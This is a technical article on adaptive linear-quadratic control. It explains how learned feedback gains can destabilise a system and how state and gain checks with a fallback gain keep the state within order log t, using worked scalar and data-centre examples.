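# Keeping a linear system bounded while a controller learns its dynamics

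## What can go wrong when a controller learns the system it is running?

An adaptive controller runs a system whose behaviour it does not fully know beforehand. It estimates from measurements how the system responds to inputs, and revises its control rule as the estimates improve. While the estimates are still poor, the revised rule may push the system away from its target, and the deviation can then grow without limit. Some safeguards keep a trusted rule in reserve and return to it whenever the measured state or the coefficients of the learned rule become too large.

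### A linear system under feedback

Most of the theory concerns a linear system that moves in discrete steps:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t

The state x_t is a list of numbers describing the system at step t. The controller chooses the input u_t, and the noise w_t is a random disturbance. The matrices A and B are fixed but unknown to the controller.

*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey that compares learning methods on simple control problems, gives the physical example of cooling a data centre. Three heat sources stand side by side, each with its own cooling device. The state holds the deviation of each source's temperature from a desired level. Without cooling, each source's next deviation is 1.01 times its current one plus 0.01 times that of each neighbour, so A has 1.01 on the diagonal and 0.01 next to it. B is the identity matrix because each device acts only on its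 own source. The fastest-growing pattern of temperatures without cooling grows by 2.4 per cent a step and doubles in 29 steps.

A controller could fix all its inputs in advance, which engineers call open-loop control. Stability often requires closed-loop control, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, explain: the input has to depend on the state that the controller observes. The simplest such rule is u_t = K x_t, where the matrix K is the feedback gain. Putting it into the system gives

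x_{t+1} = (A + BK) x_t + w_t

so whoever picks K picks the matrix that carries the state from one step to the next.

The eigenvalues of A + BK determine whether the state settles. Without noise, t steps multiply the state by (A + BK)^t, whose eigenvalues are the t-th powers of those of A + BK. If every eigenvalue of A + BK has absolute value below 1, these powers shrink to zero and disturbances die out, and K is called a stabilising gain. If even one eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, the state grows exponentially in some direction, and noise will eventually push it that way. Even with a stabilising gain, the state has no fixed bound when the noise is Gaussian, so theorems in this area use bounds that grow in proportion to log t.

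Eigenvalues determine only the long-run behaviour of a linear system. Cohen, Koren and Mansour (2019) point out in *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators Efficiently with only √T Regret* that a matrix can have all its eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude and still stretch some vectors a great deal in a single step. Control theorists use a Lyapunov function to get a quantity that shrinks at every step. Here the function is x'Px, where the matrix P makes x'Px positive for every nonzero state x. The gain K is stabilising exactly when some such P and some factor ρ below 1 satisfy (A + BK)'P(A + BK) ≤ ρP, which means that x'(A + BK)'P(A + BK)x ≤ ρx'Px for every x. Without noise, each step then multiplies x'Px by at most ρ.

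### The best gain, if A and B were known

Many gains stabilise a given system, and they differ in what they cost to run. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the problem of minimising the long-run average of x'Qx + u'Ru. The designer chooses the matrices Q and R: Q sets the price of deviations and R the price of effort. For known A and B, a single linear gain is optimal,

K = −(R + B'PB)⁻¹ B'PA

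where P is the positive definite solution of the Riccati equation

P = Q + A'PA − A'PB (R + B'PB)⁻¹ B'PA

The quantity x'Px is the extra future cost due to the system being at state x. The Riccati equation requires this to equal the cost of the current step plus the future cost from the state the best input leads to. Noise with covariance W adds deviation at every step, and the optimal average cost J is the trace of PW. Vernade and colleagues point out that, under the optimal gain and without noise, x'Px falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step, so it also serves as a Lyapunov function.

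In the data-centre example, Q is the identity and R is 1,000 times the identity, which penalizes cooling heavily. The optimal gain on the fastest-growing pattern is then only about −0.063. This gain turns the pattern's growth factor of 1.024 into a decay factor of 0.961.

A controller that does not know A and B can estimate them by least squares, choosing the matrices that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors ‖x_{s+1} − A x_s − B u_s‖² over all past steps s. The obvious way to turn these estimates into a gain is certainty equivalence, in which the controller treats the estimates as true, solves the Riccati equation with them and applies the resulting gain.

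*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the estimate of an unstable mode falls below 1, the mode appears to die out by itself, and the computed gain does little to correct it. Suppose the fastest-growing pattern in the data centre really grows by a factor of 1.024 a step and the estimate is 0.99, an error of 3 per cent. The Riccati equation then yields a gain of about −0.023 for that pattern, the true closed-loop factor is 1.001, and the temperatures keep rising slowly. In the survey's simulations of this system, certainty equivalence frequently produced gains that failed to stabilise it. The same survey reports that the method seems to work well in industrial practice, and on an easier system, a mass pushed along a line with little noise, ten observations gave a nearly optimal gain. Whether the method fails depends on the system, the amount of data and the weights in Q and R.

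### One bad estimate, worked through

Expensive input leads to too little action. Cheap input leads to the opposite failure, which is much quicker. Take a system with one state and one input:

x_{t+1} = 1.05 x_t + 0.1 u_t + w_t

Without control, the state grows by 5 per cent a step. Suppose the state weight Q is 1 and the input weight R is close to zero. The optimal gain is then close to −a/b = −1.05/0.1 = −10.5, which brings the closed-loop factor a + bK to zero, so each new state consists only of the latest noise. Any gain between −20.5 and −0.5 would stabilise the system, so the margin for error seems wide.

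Now suppose the controller has the right value for a but an early estimate of 0.04 for b. Because this estimate understates the effect of the input, the controller uses too large a gain, −1.05/0.04, or about −26. This gain would make the closed-loop factor zero if the estimate were correct, but the true factor is 1.05 − 0.1 × 26.25 = −1.575. Each correction overshoots, so the state changes sign at every step and its size grows by more than half. After 20 steps the state is almost 9,000 times as large as at the start, and the cost, which is proportional to its square, has risen by a factor of about 78 million.

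An estimate that bad is common early on. If the controller runs a stabilising gain and adds random probing noise to the input, and both this and the process noise have unit variance, the standard error of the estimate of b after 100 steps is about 0.1. That is as large as b itself, so even the sign may be wrong. Underestimating b is far more dangerous than overestimating it. If a is known exactly, any positive estimate below about 0.051 gives a destabilising gain, while an overestimate has to exceed 2.1, 21 times the true value, before the gain becomes too weak to stabilise the system.

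The penalty on the input matters as much as the size of the error. With R = 1 instead of a near-zero penalty, the optimal gain for the true system is about −1.5. The estimate of 0.04 then gives a gain of −2.8 and a closed-loop factor of 0.77, so the system is stable. Designers need a more accurate model when they want fast, aggressive control.

### Learning inside the loop

An engineer who identifies a system offline runs an experiment, then fits a model and tests the resulting gain before anyone relies on it. If a trial goes badly, the next one starts afresh. The easier simulation in the 2018 survey worked this way, with episodes of ten steps. Adaptive control gives up both the advance testing and the fresh starts. Wang and Janson (2020), in *Exact Asymptotics for Linear Quadratic Adaptive Control*, study the usual setting, a single trajectory with no independent restarts. In this setting,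 a better gain has to start from whatever state a bad gain left behind.

The controller's own feedback also limits what it can learn from the data. Under a fixed gain K, the next state depends on A and B only through A + BK, so models with the same A + BK produce the same data even if their A and B differ. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, observe that a certainty-equivalent controller may therefore keep collecting data that cannot reveal its errors.

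In the scalar system, suppose an engineer has supplied a cautious gain of −2 and the controller runs it without probing. The true pair a = 1.05, b = 0.1 and the wrong pair a = 0.93, b = 0.04 both give a closed-loop factor of 0.85, so data collected under this gain cannot distinguish them. If the controller settles on the wrong pair, certainty equivalence gives a gain of −23.25. The true closed-loop factor then becomes −1.275, and the state grows about 130-fold in 20 steps. Wang and Janson call certainty equivalence inconsistent when a controller follows it blindly, meaning that its estimates need not converge to the truth. They, like many others, address this by adding probing noise that fades with time.

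A controller that rarely updates its gain can let the state grow very large before it corrects a bad one. In the example, the controller expects a closed-loop factor of zero but observes −1.575 as the state grows, and refitting on that data after every step would soon correct the gain. Many algorithms refit rarely, though. A common schedule updates the gain at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which saves computation and simplifies the proofs. A gain picked at step 32 then stays in use until step 64, and 32 steps at a factor of −1.575 multiply the state by about two million.

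Simulations on larger systems support this. Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, ran several adaptive methods 1,000 times on a marginally unstable system similar to the data centre, starting from gains that did not stabilise it. The existing certainty-equivalence methods eventually brought the system under control, but incurred large control costs first. Lale, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Fast Stabilization in Linear Dynamical Systems*, found similar blow-ups in a method that acts on the most favourable model still compatible with the data. When its early estimates are unreliable, this method explores too little in the directions that matter for stability. They consider the problem peculiar to control and less common in bandit problems or game playing.

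More data make a destabilising gain less likely but never impossible, because Gaussian noise always has some small probability of producing disturbances that make the least-squares estimate badly wrong. Lu and Mo (2023), in *Almost Surely √T Regret Bound for Adaptive LQR*, raise this objection to methods that apply the learned gain without a safeguard.

### Keeping score with regret

Regret measures the price of not knowing the system. It is the total cost up to time T minus what the optimal controller would pay on average over the same period:

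Regret(T) = Σ (x_t'Q x_t + u_t'R u_t) − T J, summed over t = 1, …, T

A controller that never improves has regret proportional to T. In the scalar example, if the controller keeps the gain −2, the variance of the state settles at 3.6 times that of the noise, whereas under the optimal gain the two are equal. With unit noise variance and no penalty on the input, regret then grows by 2.6 per step on average. Regret of order √T means the average regret per step falls towards zero like 1/√T.

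Because the cost is quadratic, one episode of instability can outweigh the rest of the sum, so the type of guarantee matters. Suppose one run in a thousand contains the 20-step blow-up described above, starting from a state of size 1. The last step alone adds about 78 million to that run's cost, and so adds some 78,000 to the expected regret. Vignola and colleagues note that a bound on expected regret therefore has to control rare failures as well as typical behaviour. A bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ leaves out the worst runs. Lu and Mo object to such bounds in safety-critical uses because the designer must fix δ in advance and cannot change it during operation. They aim for a guarantee that holds almost surely, meaning with probability one.

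### From self-tuning regulators to regret bounds

Engineers faced the stability problem long before researchers began analyzing regret. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the search in the 1950s for autopilots that could retune themselves across a wide range of flying conditions. The MIT rule of 1958 adjusted a control parameter in the direction that reduced the tracking error, but it could make the loop unstable. During the 1960s, several researchers turned to rules derived from Lyapunov functions. Feldbaum had framed the problem in 1960 as dual control, in which a controller must probe the system to learn about it but be cautious to keep it stable.

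In *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, Åström and Wittenmark (1973) combined least-squares estimation with a regulator that minimises the variance of the output. They proved that if the estimates converge, the resulting control law is the one an engineer would compute from the true parameters. Work in the following decades supplied conditions for stability and convergence, mostly in the limit of infinite time.

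*Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári, 2011) gave the first regret bound for the linear quadratic problem, of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm repeatedly solves a hard optimisation problem. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues found the first computationally efficient algorithm with the same rate, and Mania and colleagues proved that certainty equivalence with fading exploration also achieves it. Simchowitz and Foster showed in 2020 that no algorithm can improve on √T in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

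Recent work identifies cases where regret can grow more slowly than √T. For systems close to a known nominal model, Liu (2026) shows in *Controller Identifiability* that regret of order √T is unavoidable if some change to the model is invisible under the optimal gain but alters which gain is optimal. Without such changes, logarithmic regret is possible. Vignola and colleagues extended the idea to problems with no penalty on the input. In the scalar example with R exactly zero, any small change that is invisible under the optimal gain multiplies a and b by the same factor. This leaves a/b, and therefore the optimal gain, unchanged, so the controller does not need to distinguish between these models. Their algorithm achieves expected regret of order log² T in such cases, but it still checks the state and the gain and returns to a known stabilising gain when either is too large.

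### What the controller knows at the start

The results about such fallbacks share several assumptions. The controller measures the whole state without error, A and B never change, and the noise terms are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution. The designer knows Q and R and has been given one stabilising gain K_0, the fallback gain, which may perform poorly.

Full measurement is a strong requirement, and Fisher and Annaswamy remark that real applications almost never provide it. Researchers disagree more about the assumption on K_0. Cohen and colleagues consider it not very restrictive, because operators of a real system can reasonably be expected to know how to reset it and keep it from running away. Fisher and Annaswamy consider it a barrier to practical use, because it implies either a system that is stable on its own or very good prior knowledge of the parameters. In the scalar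 example, the assumption is easy to meet. With a = 1.05, the gain −2 stabilises the system for every b between 0.025 and 1.025, a forty-fold range, so an engineer would need to know only the sign and rough size of b. The assumption can be much harder to meet in systems with many interacting states and few inputs. Some algorithms do without K_0 and search for a stabilising gain themselves.

Where K_0 is available, it simplifies the theory considerably. Lu and Mo use it to rewrite the system. Let v_t = u_t − K_0 x_t be the part of the input that goes beyond the fallback. Then

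x_{t+1} = (A + BK_0) x_t + B v_t + w_t

which has the same form as before, with v_t as the input and A + BK_0 in the place of A. All eigenvalues of the new matrix lie below 1 in absolute value, so one may treat the system as already stable and the fallback as no input at all. The cost acquires a term that mixes v_t with x_t, but this changes nothing essential: the controller can compute the learned gain K for the original system and apply v_t = (K − K_0) x_t.

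For the scalar example with K_0 = −2, the rewritten system is x_{t+1} = 0.85 x_t + 0.1 v_t + w_t. Setting v_t to zero shrinks the state by 15 per cent a step, apart from the noise. At that rate, the controller needs 56 steps to undo the growth that the gain of −26 caused in 20 steps.

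## What does it mean for the state to stay bounded when the noise has no bound?

A safety check compares the state with a threshold, so the designer has to know how large the state becomes under a stabilising gain, when nothing is wrong. Take the scalar system with a = 1.05 and b = 0.1 under the gain −5.5. The closed-loop factor is 0.5:

x_{t+1} = 0.5 x_t + w_t

Let the noise be Gaussian with variance one. Each step multiplies the variance of the state by 0.25 and adds one, so the variance settles at 1/(1 − 0.25) = 4/3 and the standard deviation at 1.155.

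### Four senses of "bounded"

Under Gaussian noise, no controller can provide the strictest guarantee, which is that the state never crosses a fixed limit M. The controller has to choose u_t before it sees w_t, so the next state is a number fixed by that choice plus a fresh Gaussian draw. The sum is least likely to land outside ±M when the fixed number is zero. Even then, for M = 5, the chance is about 6 in 10 million per step. A year at one step per second has 31.5 million steps, so even with the best controller the state would cross the limit about 18 times on average, and the chance of no crossing all year is about 1 in 70 million.

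Control engineers often prove that the state stays within a fixed limit by finding a set it cannot leave, whatever the noise does. *Output feedback stable stochastic predictive control with hard control constraints* (2018) points out that no such set exists under Gaussian noise, so the usual Lyapunov proofs for systems with bounded disturbances also fail. The paper also notes that if the input has a hard limit and A has an eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value, no controller can stabilise the system from every state. Suppose the input in the scalar system cannot exceed 10. It can then move the state by at most 1 per step, while a state of 20 grows by 1 per step on its own. The input cannot bring the state back from beyond 20, and the noise will eventually push the state there. Guarantees of slow growth in an unstable system therefore assume that the input can grow with the state.

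A weaker requirement is that the mean of x_t² stays below some constant at all times. The loop above meets it with the constant 4/3. Because the cost is quadratic, a finite average cost requires a bounded mean square, but this bound gives little information about a single run. Using only the mean square, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that |x_t| exceeds 5 at any given step to 0.053. The true probability is about 0.000015, much smaller because the Gaussian distribution has thin tails. Even the averages are harder to bound when the controller is learning. Wang and Janson (2022), in *Rate-matching the regret lower-bound in the linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics*, bound the mean fourth power of the state by a multiple of log⁴ t during the early steps. For later steps, they prove a constant bound only on what they call a stable event, which has probability at least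 1 − δ and on which the errors in the estimates and the gain stay small.

One can also fix a horizon T and ask for a limit that holds throughout it with probability 1 − δ. The tool is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. In a loop with stationary standard deviation σ, the chance that |x_t| exceeds M is at most exp(−M²/(2σ²)). Setting T times this equal to δ gives

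M = σ √(2 log(T/δ))

For T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the limit for the example is 6.1. Making the horizon a hundred times longer raises the limit only to 7.0. But the guarantee holds only up to step T, and even within that time the state may exceed the limit in up to one run in a hundred.

The results about fallback gains guarantee that, with probability one, there is a number C such that |x_t| ≤ C log t for every t from 2 onwards. C may differ from run to run, as it does in the definition of almost-sure order that Wang and Janson use, so an operator cannot use the guarantee to determine a maximum temperature. The guarantee does rule out, with probability one, any growth faster than log t, including exponential growth.

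### How large the records get

The chance that a standard Gaussian draw exceeds z is roughly exp(−z²/2), so the expected number above z among t draws is roughly t exp(−z²/2). This number falls to one at z = √(2 log t), so the largest draw should be near that value. For 100, 10,000 and a million draws, the formula gives 3.0, 4.3 and 5.3, while the median of the largest draw is 2.5, 3.8 and 4.8. The ratio of the formula to the median tends to one as t grows.

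Successive states of the loop are not independent, since each contains half of the one before. In *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables*, Hartigan (2013) proves that the ratio still tends to one for stationary Gaussian processes in which every step adds new noise and the influence of the distant past fades. He keeps only every k-th value, so that when k is large, each kept value depends very little on the earlier ones. There are t/k of these values, and log(t/k) differs from log t only by the constant log k, which becomes negligible as t grows.

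*Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence* (Herrmann, Hofert and Nešlehová, 2024) covers this kind of loop as an example. The correlation between states n steps apart is 0.5ⁿ, which falls much faster than 1/log n, so the maximum has the same limiting distribution as the maximum of independent draws. A safety check measures the absolute value of the state, so large negative values count too. *Asymptotic Inference of Autocovariances of Stationary Processes* (2011) gives the limit for the largest absolute value, which behaves like the maximum of 2t signed values. The doubling adds only log 2 to log t.

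The largest size the state reaches in the example by time t is therefore close to 1.155 √(2 log t), or 4.3 after 1,000 steps and 6.1 after a million. Knowing A and B exactly would not prevent this growth. When the penalty on input is close to zero, the optimal controller cancels everything except the latest noise, and the largest size its state reaches is still near √(2 log t).

### Why false alarms stop under a log t threshold

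Suppose the controller calls the fallback gain whenever |x_t| exceeds log t. While the loop runs with the factor 0.5, every call is a false alarm, because the gain in use already stabilises the system. The chance of a false alarm is about 46 in 1,000 at step 10, 7 in 100,000 at step 100 and 2 in a billion at step 1,000.

From step 2 onwards, these chances add up to about 2.0, so the controller can expect about two false alarms however long it runs, nearly all of them in the first 20 steps. Because the sum is finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability one, a run has only finitely many false alarms.

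The proof uses the union bound, by which the chance of any false alarm after step s is at most the sum of the chances at each later step. The chances over all steps have a finite sum, so the part after s shrinks to zero as s grows. In the example, it is 0.0023 at step 100. A run with infinitely many false alarms must have one after every s, so its probability is at most the remaining sum for every s, and hence zero. The union bound does not require independence, so the proof holds even though successive states are correlated.

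A bounded mean square alone would not be enough for this argument. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of a false alarm at step t by (4/3)/(log t)², which is 0.028 at step 1,000. The sum of these bounds over all steps is infinite.

### Constant, √(log t) or log t

The table gives the chance of a false alarm at a single step of the example loop for four thresholds.

| Threshold | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 | Sum over all steps |
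|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | infinite |
| √(log t) | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0.0013 | infinite |
| 2√(log t) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | finite |
| log t | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻³³ | finite |

A constant threshold raises alarms forever, because the state eventually exceeds any constant. A threshold of 5 raises one about every 67,000 steps. An engineer who knew the system could avoid alarms in practice by setting the threshold at 8, which the loop exceeds about once in 230 billion steps, or once in 7,400 years at one step a second. But the right constant depends on the standard deviation of the state, which depends on the unknown A and B. Also, if each alarm replaces a good gain with a worse one, alarms at any constant rate add regret proportional to T, so total regret can no longer be of order √T.

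A threshold of c√(log t) grows at the same rate as the records, so the constant c determines whether false alarms eventually stop. The chance of a false alarm at time t falls roughly like t^(−c²/(2σ²)), and the sum of these chances over time is finite only if c² exceeds 2σ², twice the stationary variance. In the example, c has to exceed 1.63. If c² is below 2σ², Hartigan's result shows that the alarms never end. For large t, the largest state so far almost certainly exceeds c√(log t), so it also exceeded the lower threshold at the time it occurred. Since c√(log t) grows without limit, new records of this kind must keep occurring, and each one raises an alarm.

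The designer cannot compute σ² without knowing the system. The scalar system with b = 0.1 has a variance of 3.6 under the cautious gain −2, so c would have to exceed 2.7. If b were 0.03, the same gain would still stabilise the system, but the variance would be about 50 and c would have to exceed 10.

With a threshold of C log t, the chance of a false alarm falls roughly like t raised to the power −C² log t/(2σ²). The exponent grows in magnitude with t, so the false-alarm probabilities have a finite sum for any positive C and σ. This is why Wang and Janson can let the designer pick any positive constant for the state threshold.

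The theorem allows any positive constant C, but it describes only the long run. The threshold overtakes the typical record only when log t exceeds 2σ²/C². In the example, this happens at step 15 for C = 1 and after about 43,000 steps for C = 0.5. For C = 0.1 it takes about 10¹¹⁶ steps, so false alarms would continue throughout any real operation. Changing the units can have the same effect. Measuring a temperature in tenths of a degree instead of degrees makes σ ten times larger, which is equivalent to dividing C by ten. The theorem doesn't require the designer to know σ, but a rough estimate of it makes the check useful.

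Any threshold that grows sufficiently faster than √(log t) ends the false alarms, so √t would also work. But after a million steps, √t would be 1,000, compared with 13.8 for log t, and a bad gain could drive the state that far before the controller reacted. The logarithm also grows so slowly that it adds little delay to the response to a real failure. Under the destabilising gain of about −26 discussed earlier, and ignoring further noise, a state of size 1 passes log t after five steps if the failure begins near step 1,000, and after six if it begins near step one million.

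### A noise bound that holds at every step

These calculations assume a fixed gain. A learning controller keeps changing its gain in response to past noise, so its states are neither stationary nor Gaussian, and the formulas for stationary records no longer apply directly. The noise is still independent and Gaussian whatever the controller does, so proofs bound the noise first and then derive what they can about the state from that bound.

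Lu and Mo bound the process noise w_k at step k together with v_k, the standard Gaussian draw that their controller scales down to make its probing noise. With n state components and noise of unit variance in each, they show that with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

max(‖w_k‖, ‖v_k‖) ≤ 2 √(n+1) √(log(k/δ)) for every k ≥ 1

Such a bound is called time-uniform, because the single probability covers all steps together.

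The proof starts from a tail bound for one step: the probability that ‖w_k‖ reaches a is at most 2^{n/2} exp(−a²/4). A union bound then combines the failure probabilities of all the steps, which must add up to at most δ. Each step could be allowed δ/T if there were a finite horizon T, but over infinitely many steps equal shares would add up to infinity, so the shares have to shrink. Lu and Mo give step k the share 6δ/(π²k²), and these shares add up to exactly δ because the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6. The first step receives 61 per cent of the total and the tenth 0.6 per cent.

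Solving for the level that uses up the share of step k gives

a_k = 2 √(log(c k²/δ)), where c = 2^{n/2} π²/6

and Lu and Mo simplify this to the bound above. The same argument for v_k uses another δ, which accounts for the 2δ. Shrinking shares cost little because they enter only through a logarithm: k² in place of k merely doubles log k. For a scalar system and δ = 0.01, the bound is 6.1 at step 1 and 9.6 at step 1,000. Typical noise records over 1,000 steps are below 4, so the bound is loose, but it grows at the right rate.

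Once the gains in use reliably shrink the state, the bound on the noise also gives a bound on the state, because each state is a sum of past disturbances with weights that fall geometrically. With a factor of 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2, so the state is at most twice the largest noise so far, plus a contribution from the starting state that fades over time. Lu and Mo, like Wang and Janson before them, conclude that the state is eventually of order √(log t), so a log t threshold eventually stays above it. Earlier on, the learned gain may still be destabilising, so the bound on the noise is not enough and the safety check has to keep the state within order log t.

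The last step is to remove δ. In Lu and Mo's algorithm, δ appears only in the proof and not in the controller, so the bounds hold for the same controller at every sufficiently small δ. They can therefore choose δ = 1/T² for each large time T, which makes the chance that the regret at T exceeds a certain multiple of √T (log T)⁵ at most 1/T². These chances have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one, the regret exceeds that level only finitely many times. This argument does not work for a controller that takes δ as an input, because changing δ would change the controller.

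## How do the state check, the gain check and the fallback work?

Wang and Janson add two comparisons per step to an ordinary certainty-equivalent controller. Before the run, the designer supplies the fallback gain K_0, a constant C_x for the state check, a constant C_K for the gain check and the strength of the probing noise. C_x can be any positive number, but C_K must exceed the norm of the optimal gain. The norm of a gain is the largest factor by which it can stretch a state, which for a scalar gain is its absolute value.

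The first two inputs come from K_0 plus probing noise. From step 2 onwards the controller repeats four operations:

1. Fit A and B by least squares to all transitions up to x_{t−1}.
2. Solve the Riccati equation with the fitted matrices to get the learned gain K̂_t. If no gain could stabilise the fitted system, use K_0 instead.
3. If ‖x_t‖ > C_x log t or ‖K̂_t‖ > C_K, replace K̂_t with K_0.
4. Apply u_t = K̂_t x_t + η_t, where the probing noise η_t is a fresh Gaussian draw whose size eventually fades.

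The two comparisons detect only signs that the learned gain may not be stabilising. The controller cannot test this directly, because the eigenvalues of A + BK̂_t depend on the true A and B, which it does not know. It keeps fitting its model while the fallback acts, using all transitions, including those produced by a bad gain. It switches back to the learned gain as soon as both comparisons pass.

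### Ten steps with a bad gain

This example uses the scalar system again, with a = 1.05, b = 0.1, a fallback gain of −2 and almost no penalty on the input. The constants are C_x = 1 and C_K = 30, and the controller refits only at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on. Wang and Janson's theorems also cover this schedule, as long as the checks still run at every step.

Suppose the fit at step 64 gives the wrong pair from the earlier example, a = 0.93 and b = 0.04. The resulting gain of −23.25 passes the gain check, although the true closed-loop factor is −1.275. The table shows one possible run. The last column is the sum of the process noise and the effect of the probing noise on the next state.

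| Step t | State x_t | Threshold log t | Gain applied | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.50 | 4.16 | −23.25 | −0.5 |
| 65 | −2.41 | 4.17 | −23.25 | 0.3 |
| 66 | 3.38 | 4.19 | −23.25 | −0.6 |
| 67 | −4.90 | 4.20 | −2 | 0.7 |
| 68 | −3.47 | 4.22 | −23.25 | −0.4 |
| 69 | 4.02 | 4.23 | −23.25 | 0.2 |
| 70 | −4.93 | 4.25 | −2 | −0.9 |
| 71 | −5.09 | 4.26 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 72 | −3.83 | 4.28 | −23.25 | −0.1 |
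| 73 | 4.78 | 4.29 | −2 | … |

At step 67 the learned gain would have produced an input of 114. The fallback produces 9.8, and the state shrinks. One step later the state is below the threshold, so the controller switches back to the learned gain, which soon drives the state up again. The state hovers around the threshold until the controller refits at step 128. Without the check, the learned gain would have multiplied the state by −1.275 at each of 64 steps, making it 5.7 million times as large.

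*Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (Lu and Mo, 2022) reports the same hovering in a simulated two-state system with a fixed threshold of 10. The hovering stopped when the fallback stayed on for a minimum dwell time of 30 steps.

With refitting at every step, one transition would be enough to correct this gain. Suppose the first 64 steps ran under K_0 with probing noise of unit variance. The fitted model predicts a state of zero at step 65, but the observed state is −2.41. The input that led there was about −35, far larger than any earlier one, so this transition carries great weight in the least-squares fit. It moves the estimates to about 1.07 and 0.11. The new gain is about −9.6, the true closed-loop factor is 0.09, and the state never reaches the threshold. The correction arrives at step 66 rather than 65 because the fit leaves out the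 newest transition. In Wang and Janson's simulations, refitting at every step lowered regret compared with refitting at powers of two. The difference was small on a stable system and larger on an unstable one.

### Why the state stays bounded

The state stays bounded even if every learned gain in the run is destabilising. The proof tracks V = x'P_0x, a Lyapunov function of the fallback loop. Without noise, each step under the fallback multiplies V by at most a factor ρ_0 < 1.

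Lu and Mo state the result for a fixed threshold M and a fixed learned gain K_1. Let W be the noise covariance, and let g be the larger of ‖A + BK_0‖ and ‖A + BK_1‖. Each step falls into one of two cases.

When the fallback acts, the mean of the next V, given the current state, is at most ρ_0 V + tr(W P_0).

The learned gain acts only when the state's norm is below M, since otherwise the check switches to the fallback. Before noise is added, one step can increase the norm to at most gM, so the mean of V at the next step is at most g²M²‖P_0‖ + tr(W P_0).

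The sum of the two bounds covers both cases:

E V_{t+1} ≤ ρ_0 E V_t + g²M²‖P_0‖ + tr(W P_0)

Starting from a state of zero and applying this repeatedly gives a geometric series, and therefore

E V_t ≤ (g²M²‖P_0‖ + tr(W P_0)) / (1 − ρ_0) for every t

The argument does not require K_1 to be stabilising. A destabilising K_1 only makes g larger. The cost of a step is at most a constant times V, so the long-run average cost is also finite, even if K_1 is destabilising and would make it infinite when used on its own.

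For the scalar system, P_0 can be 1 and ρ_0 is 0.85², or 0.72. With M = 4.16 and g = 1.275, the mean square of the state is at most 105, so its typical size is at most about 10. The states in the table stay near 5, about half this bound.

A learning controller changes its gain over time, and its threshold grows. The gain check keeps every learned gain below C_K in norm, so ‖A‖ + ‖B‖C_K can take the place of g, and C_x log t takes the place of M:

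E V_{t+1} ≤ ρ_0 E V_t + (‖A‖ + ‖B‖C_K)² C_x² ‖P_0‖ log² t + c

The constant c accounts for the process noise and the probing noise. The mean square of the state is then at most of order log² t, the bound that Wang and Janson prove. The learned gain may depend on past data in any way, because the new noise is independent of the past.

The bound for a single run works with √V, which measures length and not squared length. The fallback multiplies √V by at most √ρ_0. The learned gain brings it to at most G_t, a constant times log t. The noise then adds at most N_t, a constant times √(log(t/δ)), at every step simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. It follows that

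√V_{t+1} ≤ G_t + N_t / (1 − √ρ_0)

provided that the run starts below this level. If the inequality holds at one step, it holds at the next. Under the fallback, the right-hand side shrinks by √ρ_0 and gains N_t, which gives √ρ_0 G_t + N_t/(1 − √ρ_0). Under the learned gain, √V is at most G_t + N_t. Neither exceeds the level. Since δ can be as small as one likes, the state grows at most in proportion to log t with probability one.

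Wang and Janson bound the state without a Lyapunov function. They choose a number m such that m consecutive steps of the fallback shrink every state, then look back over the last m steps. If the state was above the threshold throughout, the fallback acted m times in a row and the state contracted. Otherwise the state was below the threshold at some point and has since grown by at most a factor of (‖A‖ + ‖B‖C_K)^m. This gives the right order of growth but very large constants. On a three-state system they simulate with C_K = 1,000, the required contraction takes m = 25 with the worse of their two fallback gains, so the bound contains a factor above 10⁷⁵. The one-step Lyapunov argument reduces this to roughly 3 × 10⁵. Neither figure is useful for setting an alarm level on a real machine.

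### What the limit on the gain does

The state check alone cannot limit how much the state grows in one step. Suppose the state is 1, well below the threshold, and an early estimate of b is 0.001. The learned gain is then about −1,050 and the next state about −104. Estimates that close to zero are rare, but without a limit on the gain they would still make the mean square of the next state infinite. This is because the chance that the estimate of b lies within ε of zero is proportional to ε, while the square of the resulting gain grows like 1/ε². A penalty on the input does not prevent this. If the estimate of a is above 1, even the smallest gain that stabilises the fitted model grows like 1/b as the estimate of b approaches zero.

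A gain that passes the gain check can still destabilise the system. In the scalar system, a gain of +5 has less than half the norm of the optimal gain, −10.5, but makes the state grow by 55 per cent a step. Only the state check catches a gain that is too weak, like the one in the data-centre example, because the gain check sets only an upper limit on the norm.

The gain limit also keeps the data informative. To tell A from B, the controller needs data in which the state and the input, taken together, vary in every direction. Given the past, the next state is a fixed vector plus fresh noise, and the next input is K times that state plus probing noise. If both noises have unit variance, the covariance matrix of the pair (x, u) is

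[ I, K' ; K, I + KK' ]

and its smallest eigenvalue is the variance in the least informative direction. This eigenvalue is at least 1/(2 + ‖K‖²).

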